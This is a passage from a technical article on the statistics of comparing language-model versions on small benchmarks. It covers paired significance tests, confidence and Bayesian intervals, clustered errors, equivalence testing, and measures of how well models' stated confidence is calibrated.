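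A variant called the *mid-p* test counts only half of the probability of the observed split. It gives a p-value of 0.031 for a 5–0 lead, so GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over Fable 5.1 would be significant. However, two equal versions with five discordant tasks produce a 5–0 split in either direction 6.25% of the time, and all of those splits are significant under the mid-p test.

Many statistics programs default to a third variant, which replaces the coin tosses with a normal approximation. It divides (b − c)² by b + c, where b and c are the wins and losses, and counts a result above 3.84 as significant. This variant is unsafe when there are only a few discordant tasks. A 4–0 lead gives 4.0, or p = 0.046, although four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight.

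On large benchmarks, variants of the significance test rarely lead to different conclusions, but they can. For the two close HellaSwag models in Kotawala's data, p is 0.049 with the normal approximation and 0.054 with the exact test, so an evaluator who picks the variant after seeing both numbers can choose whether the difference is significant at the 0.05 level. The exact test is a reasonable default for very hard benchmarks, provided that the evaluator chooses it before the first run.

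### Putting an interval around the difference

A p-value doesn't say how large the difference is, so the evaluator should also report the difference itself, (b − c)/N, with a confidence interval. In terms of wins and losses, the standard error of a paired difference from single runs is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/N ) / N

For the 7–1 split between Astra and Sol, this gives a standard error of 6.5 points and a 95% interval from 1.9 to 27.4 points. The interval excludes zero, which should mean the difference is significant, but the exact test gives p = 0.070. The interval is too narrow because multiplying the standard error by 1.96 assumes that the measured difference follows a normal curve.

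The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies that assumption for averages over many independent tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how badly it fails when there are few tasks. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks) and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and it missed more often with fewer tasks.

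Those figures average over all success rates, and the failure is worse near 0% and 100%, where scores on very hard tests often fall. Suppose a model's true success rate is 95% and the test has 41 tasks. The model will get a perfect score 12% of the time, and the formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval that contains only 100%. Across all possible scores, the interval contains the true rate about 87% of the time.

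Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and from the 15 problems of the AIME 2025 II mathematics competition. Some error bars had no width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%. On 41 tasks, the interval extends above 100% for any score with one to three failures. For Astra's score of 40 out of 41, it runs from 92.8% to 102.3%.

For a single score, the *Wilson interval* is an easy replacement. The usual interval calculates the standard error from the measured score s. Wilson's contains every true rate p from which the measured score is less than 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error calculated from p. Solving for p gives

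( s + z²/2N ± z √( s(1 − s)/N + z²/4N² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/N )

with z = 1.96. For Astra the result is 87.4% to 99.6%. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is usually wider than necessary.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals. A Bayesian method starts from a *prior*, a distribution of the plausible success rates before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution after S successes in N tasks is the Beta distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S). The middle 95% of that distribution is the *credible interval*, which contains the true rate with 95% probability if the prior is right.

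In the simulations, both the Wilson and the Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at every test size. This is weaker evidence for the Bayesian interval, because the simulated success rates came from the same distribution the method assumes, which guarantees correct coverage on average. But Wilson's interval, which uses no prior, did about as well. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of true rates, the Bayesian interval's coverage generally remained at least as good as the usual interval's.

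A simple Bayesian model for a paired difference puts a uniform prior on the proportions of tasks in the four groups. Bowyer and colleagues use this model for another kind of score and a more elaborate one for pairs. With the simple model, the 95% interval for Astra's lead over Sol is about 3 to 26 points if the split was 6–0 and about 1 to 27 points if it was 7–1. The two splits fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, but their intervals are nearly the same, and both are too wide to show whether the lead is tiny or large.

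### Scores of zero and perfect scores

If a version solves none of 41 tasks, its true success rate could be as high as 7.0% at 95% confidence, the solution of (1 − p)⁴¹ = 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives a quick approximation, 7.3%. The two-sided 95% Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals have a higher upper limit, 8.6%, because they allow only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.

The same calculation works in reverse for a perfect score. GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 problems, which is compatible with a true success rate of 93%. At that rate, it would fail about one in 14 new problems of this kind.

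A score of zero gives only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate, but it can be enough to show that another model is better if the gap is large. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems the same ten problems. ProofCouncil, a harness built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine. Astra alone solved seven, and a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. Zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. But the Kimi system solved no problem that the others missed, while ProofCouncil solved nine that it missed (p = 0.004) and Astra solved seven (p = 0.016).

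The results were not enough to separate ProofCouncil from Astra alone. ProofCouncil missed one problem. The split in its favor was 2–0 (p = 0.50) if Astra missed that problem too, or 3–1 (p = 0.63) if Astra solved it.

First Proof also reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. The two batches contain different problems, so a paired test is impossible. *Fisher's exact test*, the usual choice for small unpaired samples, holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates how often chance would divide them at least as unevenly between the two groups. It gives p = 0.58 for a rise from seven to nine out of ten, and p = 0.65 for a rise from five to seven. Neither p-value accounts for any difference in difficulty between the batches.

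### Several runs per task

McNemar's test needs a single result for each version on each task. With several runs, the evaluator should average each version's results on each task instead of pooling the attempts, then subtract one average from the other and treat the 41 differences as the data, as Miller recommends. The standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √41.

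Suppose versions A and B each attempt 41 tasks four times. They succeed equally often on 30 of the tasks. B succeeds in two more runs than A on six tasks and in one more run on three, while A succeeds in one more run than B on the other two. The differences in success rate add up to 3.25 tasks, so B leads by 7.9 percentage points. The standard deviation of the per-task differences is 0.197, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points and a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 14.0 points. With only one run per task, B's lead would have to be almost twice as large for the interval to exclude zero.

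A *sign-flip test* checks this without assuming a normal curve. If the versions are equally good, each task's difference was as likely to favour A as B. The evaluator reverses the signs of the 11 non-zero differences in all 2,048 possible combinations and counts how many give a total of at least 3.25 tasks in either direction. Here 44 do, so p = 44/2,048 = 0.021. With one run of each version, every non-zero difference is plus or minus one, and the test becomes McNemar's exact test.

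More runs reduce the lead needed for a significant result, but not the number of tasks on which the versions must differ. If only five tasks have a non-zero difference, there are 32 combinations of signs, and p can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06. At least six tasks must differ for p to fall below 0.05.

Another common choice is the *paired bootstrap*. It redraws the tasks at random with repeats allowed, as Wang did with SWE-bench Verified, and keeps both versions' results for each task together. Each redraw gives a difference between the two versions' average scores. After perhaps 10,000 redraws, the middle 95% of these differences is the interval. If tasks have several runs, each version's result for a task is its average over those runs.

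The bootstrap is convenient for complicated scores but doesn't solve the problem of small tests. Suppose one version leads 4–0 on single runs, meaning that it solves four tasks the other fails and the other solves none that it fails. No bootstrap sample can then contain a loss, and the difference is zero only in the 1.5% of samples that miss all four tasks. The interval therefore excludes zero, although the exact test gives p = 0.125. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely, much like the usual intervals. Miller recommends the usual formula for tests with many questions and considers the bootstrap unnecessary there unless the score or the sampling is complicated.

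### Related tasks

All these methods treat the tasks as independent, so they overstate the evidence when tasks are related. *Clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences, correct for this. Miller's version for a paired comparison is

SE = (1/N) √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) )

where d_ic is the difference between the two versions on task i of group c, d̄ is the average difference over all tasks, and i and j both run over every task in the group. In practice, the evaluator subtracts d̄ from every difference, adds up the results within each group, squares each group's total and adds the squares. If a group's tasks tend to favour the same version, its total is large and so is the standard error. If the tasks in a group are unrelated, their deviations partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

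Suppose a test has 60 tasks in 15 groups of four, and version B wins 12 tasks against version A, loses three and ties the rest. Its lead is 15 points, the ordinary standard error is 6.2 points and McNemar's test gives p = 0.035. But B's wins are all in three groups, where it won every task, and its losses are spread across three other groups. The clustered standard error is 11.3 points, so the lead is only 1.3 standard errors and is not significant. A sign-flip test that reverses whole groups gives p = 0.25. B may have learned three techniques that A lacks, and another set of 15 groups might not require any of them.

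How much the correction matters depends on the test. Miller calculated both standard errors for single scores of Anthropic models on DROP and RACE-H, two reading tests, and MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
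| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

DROP has about 16 questions for each text and RACE-H only about three, which partly explains the difference.

The clustered formula also relies on the central limit theorem, so it needs a large number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped tasks and found that the formula's intervals were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate, scattered around the AI's overall rate, reached the intended coverage at all sizes. An evaluator with few groups can use this kind of Bayesian model or the sign-flip test on whole groups.

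Evaluators also have to decide which problems belong in the same group. The seven problems about Sidon sets in FrontierMath Erdős are an obvious group, but two problems in different fields may also depend on the same trick. It is best to define the groups before seeing which problems each version solved.

### Where significance tests and Bayesian estimates disagree

A Bayesian calculation can also give the probability that one version is better than the other, which most readers want to know and a p-value doesn't give. With the uniform prior on the four groups of tasks, this probability depends only on the wins and losses. For a version with b wins and no losses, it is 1 − 1/2^(b+1).

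Given GPT-6.1 Sol's 5–0 lead over Claude Fable 5.1, the probability that GPT-6.1 Sol is the better model on problems of this kind is 98.4%, although McNemar's exact test finds no significant difference. Pairing makes little difference here, since treating the two scores as independent, which Bowyer and colleagues consider a reasonable and simpler alternative, gives 98.7%.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. With this prior, the remaining 1.6% probability is exactly half of the mid-p value, 0.031, and the same relation holds for any split. Announcing a winner whenever the Bayesian probability exceeds 97.5% is therefore equivalent to announcing one whenever the mid-p value is below 0.05, and it has the same rate of false alarms. So part of the disagreement is about how cautiously to treat results that can only change by whole tasks.

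The probability that one version is better also depends on the prior. In the paired simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both success rates are uniform and independent, which implies an average gap of 33 points between two models. Successive versions of one model are usually much closer than that. An evaluator who expects close versions could start as if each version had already won nine discordant tasks. The probability that GPT-6.1 Sol is better than Fable 5.1 then falls from 98.4% to 85%. The 41 results don't show which prior is right, and a developer could choose the one that favors the new version. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors because they accept that informative ones are controversial, but on a small test a uniform prior can also change the result substantially.

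Significance tests are also partly arbitrary. They start by assuming that two models have exactly the same ability, which is almost never true of different models, and they reduce a gradual scale of evidence to a yes or no. The Bayesian probability that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol is 99.2% under one of the two possible splits and 98.0% under the other, yet the exact test result is significant under only one of them.

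The better method depends on the consequences of a mistake. Someone choosing between two models with the same price should take the one with the 5–0 lead, since nothing favours the other. A laboratory that tests dozens of training methods and adopts each apparent winner has more reason to want a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Publishing the wins, losses and number of tasks lets readers do either calculation, with their own prior if they like.

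### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A non-significant result means that two equally good versions could plausibly have produced the data, but often two very unequal versions could have too. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol's measured 12-point lead over Fable 5.1 is not significant, yet the true lead could easily be 20 points.

To show that two versions are close, the evaluator needs an *equivalence test*, which assumes that they differ meaningfully unless the data show otherwise. Drug regulators use the same approach to decide whether a generic medicine works like the original. Before the runs, the evaluator sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The evaluator then tests two claims, that B is worse than A by at least the margin and that B is better by at least the margin. If the evaluator can reject both at the 5% level, the versions are equivalent within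 the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

Suppose two versions tie overall on a 41-task test, each beating the other on two tasks. The standard error of the difference in their scores is 4.9 points, so the 90% interval extends 8 points either way. The tie therefore doesn't establish that the versions are within 5 points of each other, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because the test is so small.

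If two versions both solve all 41 problems, there are no discordant tasks and the formula gives a standard error of zero. The calculation used for zero scores shows that this result is still compatible with a true discordant share of up to 7%, and all of those tasks could favour the same version. Two perfect scores on Tier 4 are therefore compatible with a true gap of up to 7 points. Showing that two versions are within 3 points of each other would take 99 tasks with no disagreements.

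More typically, the versions disagree on some tasks. If they are equally good but disagree on 10% of tasks, an evaluator needs about 950 tasks for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points. Detecting a true difference of 3 points takes about 870 tasks with the same variance. A developer who wants to replace a model with a cheaper version may need to show only that the new version isn't worse by 3 points or more, which takes about 690 tasks.

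Two versions can also be significantly different and equivalent at the same time. The 0.46-point HellaSwag gap in Kotawala's data is an example, by the normal approximation. Its 90% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8 points, so the models are equivalent if the margin is 1 point. With 41 problems, both the difference test and the equivalence test more often fail, and the evaluator can't say that the versions differ or that they are close.

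## Measuring whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Two model versions with scores too close to separate can still differ in how reliable their stated confidence is. This difference matters most on hard tasks, where many answers are wrong and few users can check them. Evaluators can measure it on the same tasks they use to compare scores.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. HLE prompts the model to write an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Asking for the confidence adds only a few tokens, however long the task is, and works with any model, including those available only through a company's own interface.

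Models use the confidence scale poorly. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers per question from three small open models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a stated confidence below 50%. The models mostly stated one of a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong.

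An evaluator can instead read the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next tokens. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models factual questions with four numbered options and recorded the probability of each number immediately after the word "Answer:". They rescaled these probabilities to fit the models' accuracy on 1,000 separate questions. They also showed each model its own answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated levels did.

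Token probabilities take no extra work to collect if the provider reveals them, but they are of little use on long tasks. Once a model has written three pages that end with "so the total is", the next token is nearly certain whether or not the reasoning is sound. A code change has no single answer token, and the probability of its exact text is tiny even if the code works, because the model could have written the same solution in many other ways.

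The third method is to run the task many times and count how often the answers agree. If 7 of 10 attempts give the same answer, the confidence in it is 70%. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, note that in earlier work on a test of short factual questions, this method was better calibrated than asking the model for its confidence. They rejected it for hard reasoning tests because it would take 100 times the compute. One run of FrontierMath Erdős could cost $20,400, so a hundred runs would cost about $2 million. Ten runs would cost less, but the resulting confidence would have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

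An evaluator who already repeats each task to reduce prediction noise can measure agreement between the answers without extra runs. This requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Code changes are harder to compare because two that work may have no line in common. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

The wording of the prompt can change the result, whichever method an evaluator uses. Han and colleagues first used HLE's prompt on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 had an average confidence of 84% and a calibration error of 24 points. They then asked models to explain their confidence as well. o3 never gave the explanation, but it stopped reporting confidence below 50%. Its average confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell to 9 points, while its accuracy hardly changed. o4-mini's calibration error was 3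 points with both prompts, so the added phrase reduced the gap between the two models from 21 points to 6.

### Four measures and a worked example

Calibration errors compare confidence with accuracy in groups of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and can't be 70% right. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups (or bins) of similar confidence. If group b holds n_b of the N answers, with average confidence conf_b and accuracy acc_b, the *expected calibration error* is

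ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

The *root-mean-square calibration error*, which HLE reports, squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more:

RMS error = √( Σ_b (n_b/N) × (acc_b − conf_b)² )

The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the confidence c_i in each answer and the result z_i, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − z_i)²

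Lower is better for all three. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them at 90% confidence and 40 at 30%, and gets 20% right in each group. The gaps are 70 and 10 points, so

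- ECE = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46
- RMS error = √(0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.1²) = 0.55
- Brier score = (12 × 0.1² + 48 × 0.9² + 8 × 0.7² + 32 × 0.3²)/100 = 0.46
- AUROC = 0.5, because right and wrong answers are equally likely to have the higher confidence.

The ECE and the Brier score both round to 0.46 by coincidence. The table compares this model with two others that also answer 20 of the 100 questions correctly.

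| Model | ECE | RMS error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Says 20% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Same confidences as the example, but all 20 right answers are among the 60 at 90% | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which answers to trust. The third has the same ECE as the first but is much more useful, because all 40 of its answers at 30% confidence are wrong, so a user can discard them. An evaluator who reports only the ECE would rank the second model far ahead and miss the difference between the other two.

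Miscalibration is also the easier fault to repair, because relabelling the confidence levels can correct it but can't make the first model's confidence informative. If a developer relabels the third model's 90% as 33% and its 30% as 0%, its calibration error falls to zero and its Brier score falls to 0.13, the best of the three. Its AUROC stays at 0.75 because relabelling keeps the answers in the same order.

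Training can also lower the ECE without raising the AUROC. Wang, Luo and colleagues found this when they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for correct answers minus the squared error of its stated confidence. The model shifted its answers among a few confidence values it used often until its average confidence matched its accuracy, but it did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

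The Brier score reflects both qualities. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states c, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The second term is zero only when c equals p, so a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. The first term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and it is smaller for questions the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. Two versions can therefore have different Brier scores because of their accuracy alone. If both always state 90% confidence, a version that is right 50% of the time scores 0.41, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 0.33.

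### Scale's study of OpenAI's reasoning models

Han and colleagues at Scale AI investigated why o3 and o4-mini, then new, had much lower calibration errors on HLE than earlier models. The last column of the table gives each model's calibration error after they replaced its stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100 and left its answers unchanged.

| Model on HLE | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | With random confidence |
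|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini, text only | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |

o3's stated confidences were not significantly better than random numbers, although its calibration error alone makes it look like a large advance. The other three models were significantly worse than random numbers. o3's confidences were spread almost evenly over the scale, whereas o1's were mostly high. Han and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence in ten groups and found no strong relation. On a test where most answers are wrong, any model can lower its calibration error just by stating lower confidence.

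The random baseline depends on accuracy. For confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an accuracy of p, the expected RMS error is

√( 1/12 + (0.5 − p)² )

which is 29 points at an accuracy of 50% and 58 at 0% or 100%. For o3, the formula gives 41 rather than Scale's 36. Scale's other figures also seem slightly low. An RMS error over all answers can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, yet o1's gap is 85 points and its reported error is 83. A program that skipped the most confident group of answers would produce both discrepancies. They are small and similar for all four models, so they don't change the comparison, but an evaluator should not set a calibration error from one program beside one from another.

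o3's lower confidence might have been a sign that it recognised hard questions. Han and colleagues checked this on GSM8K, where all four models were right about 96% or 97% of the time and should have been confident.

| Model on GSM8K | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.4% | 100% | 4 |
| o3-mini | 96.2% | 100% | 4 |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 99% | 3 |
| o3 | 96.7% | 84% | 24 |

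The order is reversed on this test. o1's stated confidence was almost always 100%, which was close to its accuracy, while o3 was underconfident. So at least part of o3's apparent improvement on HLE came from its lower stated confidence in general. Every model's average confidence was lower on HLE, so confidence did depend somewhat on difficulty, but o1's fell by only 7 points while its accuracy fell by 88.

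Testing only on GSM8K would have made o1 look better calibrated, while testing only on HLE would have favored o3. Comparing versions on both an easy and a hard test guards against this mistake, because a version that just states lower confidence on every question will improve on one test and get worse on the other.

### The same accuracy with very different calibration

Calibration errors on HLE have fallen since the first models. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) measured a calibration error of 89 for GPT-4o, at 2.7% accuracy, and 50 for GPT-5, at 25.3% accuracy, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. GPT-5 was more accurate than o3 but had a higher calibration error, so a newer model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

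On Scale Labs' current leaderboard, the models in second and third place have nearly the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. A table of Scale Labs' results from May 2026 lists the third-place model as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

The accuracy gap of 0.06 points amounts to one or two questions, and its standard error is about 1.4 points without pairing the models' answers by question, so it is no evidence that either model is better. When a calibration error is far above zero, chance affects it about as much as it affects accuracy, so each model's calibration error has a standard error of roughly 1 point. The calibration gap of 31 points is therefore more than 20 times its own standard error. Gemini's calibration error also changed little over time. Scale Labs listed the same model in February 2026 at 45.90% accuracy with a calibration error of 50, which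 is within 1 point of its May figure.

The difference in calibration is very likely real, although systematic errors are a more plausible alternative explanation than chance. Faulty answer keys inflate calibration error most for a very confident model, but the repairs by Zhai and colleagues lowered it by only 7 to 10 points. The second-placed model may also have skipped some questions, since its margin of error of plus or minus 2.00 points fits about 2,390 graded answers, while Gemini's 1.96 fits all 2,500. If the missing 110 or so counted as wrong, its accuracy would fall to 44.4%, 2 points behind Gemini. Even if it had answered all of them wrongly with 100% confidence, its calibration error would have been at most 29.

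Its meaning for a user is less certain. At an accuracy of 46%, a calibration error of 51 is about what a model would get by giving 97% confidence for every answer, and much worse than the 29 points expected from random confidence. An error of 20 is better than random, but the second-placed model could get it by giving confidence near 66%, or near 26%, for every answer. The leaderboard doesn't include AUROC, which could rule this out. Calibration error also has no sign, so a model with an error of 20 may be overconfident, underconfident or a mix of both.

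The top entry has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. Its higher accuracy makes it the better choice for someone who will check every answer. Someone who will act on answers above a certain confidence may do better with the second-placed model, if its confidence also tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

Evaluators are now moving to HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists the original HLE among its legacy evaluations. Scale Labs' front-page overview gives HLE-Diamond accuracies of 60.6% and 55.0% for the top two models, with margins of error of about 3 points, but does not report calibration error.

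### Testing a difference between two versions

The Brier score is the easiest measure to test because each question has its own value. The evaluator subtracts version B's squared error from version A's on each question and analyzes the differences as paired data. The evaluator uses a sign-flip test if there are few questions and clustered standard errors if the questions are related.

Suppose A is the model from the worked example, and B gives the same 100 answers but reports 60% confidence wherever A reports 90%. B's squared error is lower by 0.45 (0.81 − 0.36) on each of the 48 wrong answers in that group and higher by 0.15 on each of the 12 right ones. The versions tie on the other 40 questions. B's Brier score is lower by 0.198, with a standard error of 0.025, so the difference is about eight standard errors. Without pairing, the standard error would be 0.038. The two versions have no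 discordant tasks, so a test of accuracy could not distinguish them.

The evaluator should report the accuracy difference next to the Brier score, because accuracy also affects that score. If B solves more tasks than A and has a better Brier score, its stated confidence may still match its accuracy no better than A's does.

Calibration errors and the AUROC can't be computed for a single question, so the evaluator needs the paired bootstrap. For each redraw, the evaluator has to repeat the whole calculation for both versions, including the sorting into groups.

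Grouped errors have a bias that the bootstrap doesn't remove. A perfectly calibrated model should have a calibration error of zero, but the accuracy in each group varies by chance, and the formula counts a deviation in either direction as error. If a perfectly calibrated model spreads its confidences evenly over ten groups, its expected ECE depends on the size of the test:

| Questions | Answers per group | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
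|---|---|---|
| 41 | About 4 | 16 points |
| 100 | 10 | 10 points |
| 2,500 | 250 | 2 points |

The size of the bias depends on how a version uses the confidence scale, so it can distort comparisons between versions. On 100 questions, a version that always says 95% and is right 95% of the time puts all its answers in one group, and its expected ECE is about 2 points. A perfectly calibrated version that uses the whole scale has an expected ECE of about 10 points. The less informative version looks better calibrated, although both are perfectly calibrated. Bootstrap intervals also tend to be too high, because resampling the questions adds more noise.

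Using fewer groups reduces the bias but can hide real errors. Suppose a version is right 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%, and 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 60%. A single group containing equal numbers of these answers shows no error. The evaluator should choose the groups before the first run and use the same rule for both versions.

A simulation shows how much of a measured calibration error is bias. The evaluator keeps a version's stated confidences, randomly marks each answer right or wrong using its stated confidence as the probability of being right, and calculates the calibration error. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of errors that a perfectly calibrated version with those confidences would show. A measured error inside that range is not evidence of miscalibration. The Brier score avoids this bias because it doesn't group answers, so it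 is a good choice for the main test when there are only a few dozen tasks.

### Refusals to answer

When a version declines a question, it gives neither an answer nor a confidence, so which version looks better calibrated can depend on how declined questions are counted. Suppose version A answers all 100 questions. On 60 of them, it states 60% confidence and gets 30 right. On the other 40, it states 50% confidence and gets 2 right. Version B does the same on the first 60 but declines the other 40.

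| Version and rule | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | 24 points | 0.26 |
| B, leaving out refusals | 50% | 10 points | 0.26 |
| B, counting refusals as wrong at 0% confidence | 30% | 6 points | 0.16 |
| B, counting refusals as wrong at 100% confidence | 30% | 46 points | 0.56 |

None of these rules is satisfactory. If refusals are left out, B's own refusals determine which questions it is scored on. Counting them at 0% confidence gives a perfect Brier score to a version that refuses everything, and counting them at 100% penalizes B for confidence it never stated. A grading program that fills in 100% whenever it finds no confidence would apply this last rule without anyone noticing.

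Refusals are also a poor measure of low confidence. Kumaran and colleagues recorded their models' confidence on 1,000 questions with no option to abstain, then asked the same questions with that option. Low confidence strongly predicted abstention. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, raising the internal activity associated with confidence reduced abstentions, and lowering it increased them. But abstention also depends on a threshold that shifts with the instructions, so two versions with identical confidence can refuse at different rates. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions. A model may also refuse a biology question for safety reasons even if it could answer it correctly.

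The cleanest design follows the first step of that experiment. The prompt requires a best answer and a confidence for every question, and the evaluator reports any remaining refusals separately for each version. The evaluator can then compare confidence on questions both versions answered. The result applies only to those questions, which are probably easier than the rest.

If users will encounter refusals, the evaluator can test refusing separately with a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −k for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 50% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 3. The prompt must state the same rule for both versions. If the evaluator already has forced answers, they can also calculate the score for any k by counting each answer with stated confidence below the threshold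 as a refusal.

### Whether confidence makes a hard task more informative

A hard task can be very informative about which version's confidence is more trustworthy. In the example where B's stated confidence is 60% instead of 90%, the usual power formula gives about 12 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The formula is unreliable for so few questions, but detecting a small accuracy gap takes hundreds. Confidence is useful even when every version fails every task. Four of the five models on FrontierMath Erdős solved none of its 68 problems. If one of these four had reported 5% confidence in its proofs and another 60%, their Brier scores would have been 0.0025 and 0.36, even though their accuracy was equal. The AUROC would be undefined, because it needs at least one right answer.

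Stated confidence is weak evidence of which version solves more tasks. It could help a lot if it were perfectly calibrated. For a task that a version has a 30% chance of solving, one attempt gives a 0 or a 1, while perfectly calibrated confidence would give 0.3 directly, without any prediction noise. But on hard tests, stated confidence is off by tens of points, and the accuracy gaps in question are a few points. On HLE, o1 and o3-mini had the highest average confidence of the four OpenAI models and the lowest accuracy, so ranking by confidence would have put the two weakest models first.

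When grading is the main expense, as it is for proofs that a mathematician has to read, a safer way to use confidence is to grade a sample of answers and use the confidences on many ungraded answers to correct for a sample that happened to be easy or hard. The correction relies on the correlation r between confidence and correctness, which the evaluator measures in the graded sample. It can reduce the variance of the estimated accuracy by at most a fraction r². In the worked example, the third model has an AUROC of 0.75 and an r of 0.41, so the variance falls by up to 17%, equivalent to grading about 20 more answers for every 100. The first model has an AUROC of 0.5, so the gain is zero.

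Better measures of confidence might raise that limit. Kumaran and colleagues also decoded the models' internal activity just before the answer and found that it contained more information about confidence than either the token probabilities or the stated level. Decoding this activity requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

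## Why models are most overconfident on the hardest tasks

A model's stated confidence can be about right on an easy test and far too high on a hard one. OpenAI's o1 was 4 points overconfident on GSM8K and 85 points overconfident on HLE. People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. They tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a 1977 paper in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked whether people who know more are also better judges of how much they know.

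### A test with known difficulty

Michael and colleagues looked for the effect in 11 language models. Across their question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test, where accuracy was low, and underconfident on science and reading questions, where it was high. But those tests differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes.

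Each LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so a model's score doesn't depend on luck or a possibly faulty answer key.

On the hardest questions, which had a margin of 1 year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%, so they were about 25 points overconfident. On the easiest, which had a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%, so they were about 12 points underconfident.

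The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means confidence follows difficulty fully and 1 means it doesn't respond at all. The reasoning models averaged 0.168 and the other six models 0.732. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence averaged about 80% and barely changed whether the margin was one year or twenty.

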